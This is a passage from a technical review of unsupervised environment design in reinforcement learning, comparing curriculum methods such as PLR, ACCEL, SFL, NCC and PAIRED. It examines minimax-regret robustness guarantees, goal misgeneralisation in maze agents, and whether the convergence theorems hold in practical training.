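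Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly even on the 512 sample levels, so their problem was not a failure to generalise from those levels. Even when ACCEL's buffer started with the sample levels, its random edits soon moved the curriculum away from the task. A version of DRED that used ACCEL's edits but kept the gradual increase in $\eta$ did much better, and only DRED with the autoencoder did better still. Much of the benefit therefore came from controlling the mix of levels.

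Garcin and colleagues designed the task to make drift harmful, so these margins probably overstate the effect in ordinary mazes. Drift also affects DR here, because DR draws tiles without regard to the target task.

Selecting among levels that belong to the task can raise average performance. Garcin and colleagues trained students on 200 fixed levels of each Procgen game. PLR with the L1 value loss scored 30 per cent higher than uniform sampling on unseen levels, averaged over the 16 games. BigFish contributes a large part of this gain, but the average gain over the other 15 games is still about 21 per cent.

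They suggest that PLR makes it harder for students to memorise levels. A student must recognise each training level to predict its return perfectly, so a very low value loss can be a sign of memorisation. PLR replays levels with very low value loss less often. A simple classifier could identify the current level from the student's internal representation 49 per cent of the time with uniform sampling, but only 35 per cent with PLR.

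In Miner, however, PLR lowered the student's score on the training levels from 12.6 to 11.3 and left its test score almost unchanged. Adding training levels helped the student trained with uniform sampling but not the one trained with PLR. The shift-induced gap closely matched the drop in training score under PLR.

### Rare levels that average training neglects

A slightly lower average return may be worth accepting if levels that are rare in training become common in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this in connection with *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a student keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

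In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is almost as good as going to the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*. A *distinguishing level* is one where pursuing the proxy goal can earn much less than pursuing the true goal.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share $q$ of training and a much larger share $q'$ of deployment. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $q \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its average true return falls more than $q'C$ short of the best. For example, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses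 at most 1 on each distinguishing level and is optimal on all the others. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $q$.

They also prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in deployment, because the mouse sees the whole maze and has no irreducible regret.

For example, suppose one training level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that never finds the cheese in those levels loses at most 0.001 on average in training, but it could lose 0.95 if 95 per cent of deployment levels are of this kind. A mouse with a maximum regret of 0.05 loses at most 0.05 in either setting. It might therefore do up to 0.05 worse than the first mouse in training, but at least 0.90 better in deployment.

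The comparison gives both objectives the same tolerance $\varepsilon$, which favours minimax regret. Getting within 0.05 of the best return on every level is much harder than getting within 0.05 on average. DR could offer the same protection on the rare levels only if training brought average regret down to 0.00005. The first theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but it doesn't predict which near-optimal policy training will find.

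In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world experiments, domain randomisation (DR) led to goal misgeneralisation, and regret-based UED methods were more robust to it. The more advanced UED methods misgeneralised less often, but they did not always find minimax regret policies. The clearest failure was in the Keys and Chests task, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than DR until it was given the exact best return on each level.

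Other scores may not find the rare levels either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a teacher that minimises return can also produce goal misgeneralisation if some levels have a low maximum return. They did not test learnability, which would be zero on the distinguishing levels if the mouse always fails there.

Even exact regret can help only if the simulator can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them.

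### What the CVaR curves show

Comparing CVaR at low α with CVaR at α = 100 per cent, which is average success, shows how large a trade-off is. In the two-policy example, suppose rare levels make up 1 per cent of the total and regret is the fraction of attempts that fail.

| α | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
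| 100% | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The curves cross at 5 per cent. Choosing B improves success on the worst levels but lowers the average. If one policy's curve were at least as high as the other's at every α, choosing it would not require this trade-off.

Rutherford and colleagues found no clear trade-off in single-robot JaxNav. SFL outperformed the baselines on the worst levels, and its success rate on 10,000 random solvable levels was also slightly higher. The same was true in Minigrid.

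Two methods can have similar average success rates but differ greatly on the worst levels. Raising success on the worst 1 per cent of levels from 0.2 to 0.6 adds only 0.004 to the average, and a small loss on common levels could cancel that gain. In the level-by-level comparisons, a baseline beat SFL on some levels, but SFL generally did better on more of them.

SFL selects levels by learnability, so its curve doesn't show how much minimax regret itself lowers average performance. The oracle that trained on solvable levels with near-exact regret is a closer test, and it matched SFL's robustness. JaxNav may also be a favourable case. If every map has a safe route and the robot can see enough to find it, one policy can do well almost everywhere. In the fruit game, however, no amount of training lets the student do well on both kinds of level. A trade-off can also arise without hidden facts,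 as it did when Gilewicz and colleagues compared ACCEL with training on easy random levels.

### Mixing the two aims

A common compromise is to train on a mix of random and selected levels. Monette and colleagues observe that PLR and SFL tend to work best with such a mix, although SFL did better in JaxNav with a higher share of selected levels.

In the two-policy example, suppose a share $\lambda$ of training levels is random and an exact regret teacher chooses the rest. With rare levels at 1 per cent, the student's average regret in training is $0.01\lambda + (1-\lambda)$ under A and 0.2 under B, so B is better until about 81 per cent of the levels are random. An ideal student would still choose B if half the levels were random, so mixing in random levels doesn't necessarily produce a policy halfway between the two. Random levels can still help a real student by giving it practice on levels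 the teacher neglects.

Another approach is to stop the teacher from concentrating on a few levels. In Monette and colleagues' method, NCC, the teacher chooses a probability $y_i$ for each stored level to maximise

$$\sum_i y_i s_i - \kappa \sum_i y_i \log y_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the level's score and $\kappa$ sets the reward for spreading training out. For fixed scores, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{s_i/\kappa}$. A small $\kappa$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a large one approaches uniform sampling.

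If the buffer contains 100 levels, one of them rare, and the student follows policy A, exact regret is 1 on the rare level and zero on the rest. The teacher would choose the rare level 99.6 per cent of the time at $\kappa = 0.1$, 60 per cent at $\kappa = 0.2$ and 2.7 per cent at $\kappa = 1$. A very large $\kappa$ makes sampling uniform over the buffer, but if the buffer holds mostly high-scoring levels, the student still trains on a different mix than it would under DR.

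## Do the robustness guarantees hold in practical training?

The equilibrium theorem applies only if the student and teacher reach a Nash equilibrium of the regret game. In that case, no policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the student's. Mead and colleagues still state the guarantee this way in 2026. Real training meets few of the theorem's conditions exactly.

| Assumption | Real training |
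|---|---|
| The game is finite | A maze has finitely many layouts, but network weights vary continuously, and so do the forces in the hopping-robot task |
| The teacher's payoff is exact regret | Exact regret is available in Minigrid mazes, while most other environments need an estimate such as PVL or MaxMC |
| The teacher can choose any level | A replay teacher can choose only levels that sampling or editing has already produced |
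| Training reaches equilibrium | PAIRED, PLR and SFL have no proof of this |
| For PAIRED, the generator and antagonist jointly play a best response | Each network follows its own gradient |

The last condition matters because without it, an equilibrium can leave the student with regret. Suppose PAIRED's generator always builds level A, which both agents solve, and neither has learned to solve level B. If only the generator changes, building B instead, the gap between the agents is still zero. The antagonist has no reason to learn B, because the generator never builds it. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, yet the student's regret on B is 1. Dennis and colleagues prove that even without the joint condition, the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is true here because both solve A and fail B.

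### Near an equilibrium

Training rarely ends exactly at an equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a student whose average regret on the teacher's levels is within $\delta_s$ of the lowest possible, and a teacher whose levels have average regret within $\delta_t$ of the student's maximum. Write $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average regret of policy $\pi$ on the teacher's distribution $\Lambda$. Then

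$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le G(\pi;\Lambda)+\delta_t \le \min_{\pi'} G(\pi';\Lambda)+\delta_s+\delta_t \le \min_{\pi'}\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')+\delta_s+\delta_t .$$

The last step holds because a policy's average regret can't exceed its maximum regret. If $\delta_s$ is 0.05 and $\delta_t$ is 0.1, the student's worst-case regret is within 0.15 of the minimum.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a finite set of levels that the student fully observes. The chain of inequalities needs neither condition, so a finite game matters mainly because it ensures that an equilibrium exists. Measuring $\delta_s$ is hard because it requires comparing the student with every possible policy, while gradient training tests only small changes to the current one. Measuring $\delta_t$ is no easier, because it requires finding the level with the highest regret in the whole space.

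PLR's teacher would not play a best response even if its regret scores were perfect. In the Minigrid experiments of Monette and colleagues, PLR's buffer holds 4,000 levels, and 30 per cent of the replay probability depends on how long ago a level was last played. The top-ranked level receives about 8 per cent of replays. If that level's regret were 1 and every other level's were 0.5, $\delta_t$, the teacher's shortfall from a best response, would be about 0.46.

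### The robust PLR theorem

The bound on worst-case regret for PLR comes from a more general theorem. Jiang and colleagues consider a student with two teachers, the first of which chooses the level with probability $p$. If the teachers' payoffs never differ by more than $B$, an equilibrium of this game is a $2B(1-p)$-approximate equilibrium of the game with only the first teacher. Robust PLR removes this error by having the student learn only from the regret teacher's levels.

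Their proof includes an example in which random levels do serious damage. The following version has returns between 0 and 1, $p = 0.5$, and two special levels, A and B, among a great many ordinary ones.

| Policy | Return on A | Return on B | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise favouring A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
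| Compromise favouring B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Choosing between the two specialists at random gives a largest regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. But if half the training levels are A or B, in equal numbers, and the other half are random, a specialist's average return is 0.25 and a compromise's is 0.3, so the student learns to mix the two compromises. Its expected return on A falls to 0.3, and its largest regret rises to 0.7. If the student trained only on A and B, the specialists would average 0.5 and it would choose them.

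The theorem assumes the regret teacher has access to every level, but in the algorithm the teacher can replay only levels that random generation has found. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that replay methods depend completely on the quality of those levels.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. In mazes with 25 walls, robust PLR had an average test return of 0.6 after 250 million steps, compared with 0.5 for PLR. The gap was within the standard errors, but robust PLR had made only half as many updates. After 500 million steps, when it had made as many updates as PLR had after 250 million, it reached 0.7, a statistically significant lead. In CarRacing, its students also tended to have higher minimum returns than those trained with the baselines.

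Later experiments often favoured training on random levels as well as replayed ones. Ordinary PLR beat robust PLR in JaxUED's 60-wall mazes and in Yuan and colleagues' Craftax tests. It also led by 5 points in Yuan and colleagues' mazes, where both methods made the same number of updates. These results do not contradict the theorem, which describes the policy at equilibrium and not how quickly a student far from equilibrium improves.

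### Why training can go in circles

Two players that each follow their own gradient may never settle, even in a tiny game. Take the two T-mazes, which look the same to the student but need opposite turns. Suppose the student turns left with probability $\tfrac12 + a$ and the teacher chooses the left-hand maze with probability $\tfrac12 + b$. The student's average regret is

$$1 - 4ab .$$

The equilibrium is $a = b = 0$, where both players toss a coin. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the student reducing regret and the teacher raising it, the updates are

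$$a \leftarrow a + 4\eta b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - 4\eta a .$$

When the student favours left turns, the teacher shifts to the right-hand maze. The student then learns to turn right, the teacher shifts back, and the cycle repeats. Each step multiplies $a^2 + b^2$ by $1 + 16\eta^2$, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. At $\eta = 0.05$, a full cycle takes about 32 steps and nearly doubles their distance from it. Eventually the student alternates between always turning left and always turning right, and its largest regret swings between 1 and 2. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

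The T-maze game is linear in each player's probability, so its only problem is cycling. With neural networks, each player's objective also has many local optima as a function of its weights, and a player can get stuck at a poor one. Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is therefore unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. They also object that the original theory models the student as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, which is not what PPO trains. PAIRED has shown both cycling and getting stuck, as it oscillated mildly in mazes, while in CarRacing its student collapsed and never recovered.

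### A teacher with a convergence proof

Monette and colleagues replace the teacher's network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed set. This makes the teacher's side of the problem simple enough for a proof. Their method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), solves

$$\min_x \max_y \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\text{Regret}_i(\pi_x) \;-\; \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \log y_i ,$$

where $x$ stands for the student's weights, $y_i$ is the probability of choosing level $i$, and $\kappa$ is the weight on entropy. The teacher starts with equal probabilities, and training repeats these steps:

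1. Draw levels according to $y$ and have the student play them.
2. Calculate the student's regret on every level in the set.
3. Move the student's weights one step in the direction that raises its return on the drawn levels.
4. Add $\eta_y\,[\text{Regret}_i - \kappa(1+\log y_i)]$ to each $y_i$, then replace $y$ with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

The entropy term gives the teacher a single best response to any student, and that response shifts smoothly as the student changes instead of jumping from one level to another. The teacher also learns much faster than the student, so it stays close to its best response.

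The T-mazes show why this helps. With $\kappa = 1$ and a teacher fast enough to reach its best response before each student step, $b$ is approximately $-a$. The student's update becomes $a \leftarrow a - 4\eta a$, so at $\eta = 0.05$ its bias shrinks by about 20 per cent per step, and the student converges to choosing each arm with equal probability.

For the proof, the number of levels, the episode length and the rewards must be bounded. The student's network must respond smoothly to changes in its weights and give every action at least a small probability, and the teacher must give every level a probability of at least $\xi$. Under these conditions, NCC finds a policy where the gradient of the student's objective, evaluated against the teacher's best response, is shorter than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The number of iterations is at most a constant times

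$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2\,\ell^3}{\kappa\,\varepsilon^4} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much the objective could improve from its starting value, and $\ell$ is a limit on how quickly the gradients can change. The second term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, since halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes that term 16 times larger and the first term only 4 times larger. When $\varepsilon$ is small, halving it also means each iteration needs about four times as many episodes per level.

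For realistic settings, the bound is too large to guide practice. The formula for $\ell$ includes the term $\kappa/\xi$, and $\xi$ can't exceed $1/N$, so $\ell$ is at least $\kappa N$. In Minigrid, Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and an entropy weight of 0.032 with exact regret, which makes $\ell$ at least 128. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term alone exceeds a trillion iterations, even before including the unknown constant. A normal SFL run in Minigrid takes about 4,400 updates. The bound is an upper limit, so training may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

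### What the convergence theorem leaves open

A policy can perform badly even when the gradient of its regret is small. Suppose a student solves the only level with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is its only weight. The gradient of its regret has length $p(1-p)$. A student that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a gradient of about 0.0001, so it satisfies a tolerance of 0.001 although its regret is 0.9999. The approximate-equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply, because another policy could do far better on the same level.

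Even a global minimum would not be exactly a minimax regret policy, because the entropy term changes the objective. Against the teacher's best response, the objective is

$$\kappa \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\text{Regret}_i/\kappa},$$

which can exceed the largest regret by up to $\kappa \log N$. With the Minigrid settings, that is about 0.27. The best policy under this objective could therefore have a largest regret up to 0.27 above the minimum, a lot when the best return is below 1.

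The theorem also guarantees only that at least one policy visited during training meets the tolerance, so training can pass through that policy and end with a worse one. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final policy to future work. The guarantee covers only the levels in the set, and 4,000 mazes are a negligible fraction of the roughly $10^{34}$ possible ones.

### The version used in the experiments

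Monette and colleagues drop several of the theorem's assumptions in practice because keeping them made students perform worse.

| Part of NCC | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Fixed set | New levels can replace low-scoring ones |
| Student's update | One REINFORCE step per batch | PPO, with several passes over the data in some environments |
| Step sizes | Fixed | Adaptive |
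| Teacher's score | Regret or negative return | Any score, including learnability |

In Minigrid, NCC considers 256 new levels at every iteration, which changes the game the two players are trying to solve. In Craftax, it keeps the set of levels fixed but reduces the entropy weight throughout training, to a tenth of its starting value after about 1,000 iterations. In XLand-Minigrid, the entropy weight is zero, which removes the term that made the proof possible.

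The learning rates are also much closer together than in the proof, where the teacher's rate exceeds the student's by a factor proportional to $(\ell/\kappa)^2$. For 4,000 levels, this factor is at least 16 million times an unknown constant. In Minigrid with exact regret, the listed rates are 0.005 for the teacher and 0.001 for the student, a ratio of five. The adaptive optimiser rescales both rates, so the effective ratio may differ.

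The game is no longer zero-sum when the teacher maximises learnability. If a student's success rate on a level rises from 0.25 to 0.5, its return improves and the level's learnability rises from 0.19 to 0.25, so both players gain. In the regret game, the teacher loses whatever the student gains. The proof therefore doesn't apply to learnability, or to the generalised learnability score that NCC uses in Craftax.

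### Exact regret and learnability in the tests

NCC with exact regret produced the most robust Minigrid students, which far outperformed those from every other method on the worst solvable levels. Rutherford and colleagues argued that learnability improves learning, but Monette and colleagues suggest that regret's zero-sum structure may still lead to more robust policies in the end. The result is better evidence for the theory's objective than for its theorem, because the winning version used a changing set of levels.

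On XLand-Minigrid, NCC with learnability, which has no robustness guarantee, clearly performed best. Extra computing time doesn't explain its lead over SFL, since an NCC run took 3 hours 32 minutes and an SFL run 9 hours 17 minutes. PLR and domain randomisation were faster, at about 2 hours 45 minutes each.

The regret version of NCC had to use PVL there, so the result doesn't count against exact regret.

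### Is the theory at fault, or the estimates?

Defenders of minimax regret argue that the objective is sound and that current methods fail because they approximate it badly. Their best evidence comes from the three grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where a proxy goal such as "go to the corner" usually works but fails on rare levels. In two of the tasks, students trained with domain randomisation learned the true goal only once the proxy failed on about 10 per cent of training levels. In the third, where a mouse must go to the cheese and not to a dish that usually holds it, about 1 per cent was enough. ACCEL, when given the exact best return for each level, was robust in all three tasks even when the proxy failed on only one training level in 100,000.

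When the training distribution contained no rare levels at all, ACCEL's success depended on whether its edits could create them. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a common level into a rare one, so the teacher had no rare levels to select. When the edits could do this, ACCEL was able to prevent the failure. Accurate regret estimates therefore aren't enough if the teacher can't reach the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to make better teachers, since they should be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret.

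Critics doubt that better estimates would be enough. Monette and colleagues object that earlier guarantees assume convergence without establishing it, and that the student may learn nothing from a high-regret level. Mitsides and colleagues consider exact regret intractable in complex environments. Better estimates also cannot solve the problem of irreducible regret.

The most direct way to test the defenders' claim is to replace an estimate with exact values, and the results are mixed. Using exact best returns fixed ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests. In Minigrid, exact regret worked well in NCC but did not improve PLR. A better estimate would not have prevented PAIRED's collapse in CarRacing either.

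The defenders' evidence also comes from favourable conditions. The student sees the whole grid, so it has no irreducible regret, and a graph algorithm can compute the best return. Where no such algorithm exists, researchers can't tell whether a failure comes from the regret estimate or from the optimisation.

### Worst-case tests on robots and larger systems

Directly testing the guarantee would require freezing a trained student and searching for the level where its regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest with a small test in which they kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Students trained with more advanced methods reached the cheese at more of these positions, although the maps show only one training run per setting.

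The evidence from simulated robots and vehicles is less direct. Dennis and colleagues trained a hopping robot against a teacher that applied forces to its joints, then tested it with different masses and levels of friction. PAIRED's students were more robust than students whose teacher tried to minimise their return, but the experiment had no domain randomisation baseline. The minimum returns in CarRacing cover only a small set of test tracks. Gilewicz and colleagues tested four-legged robots on a large sample of terrains and averaged success over the worst quarter, while the driving experiments averaged success over recorded scenes.

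In XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, Monette and colleagues measured performance on the worst sampled levels and found roughly the same ranking of methods as in their main tests. These environments are far more varied than a maze, but a sample of levels can easily miss rare failures. None of these experiments searches the full level space for the student's worst level, and all take place in simulation.
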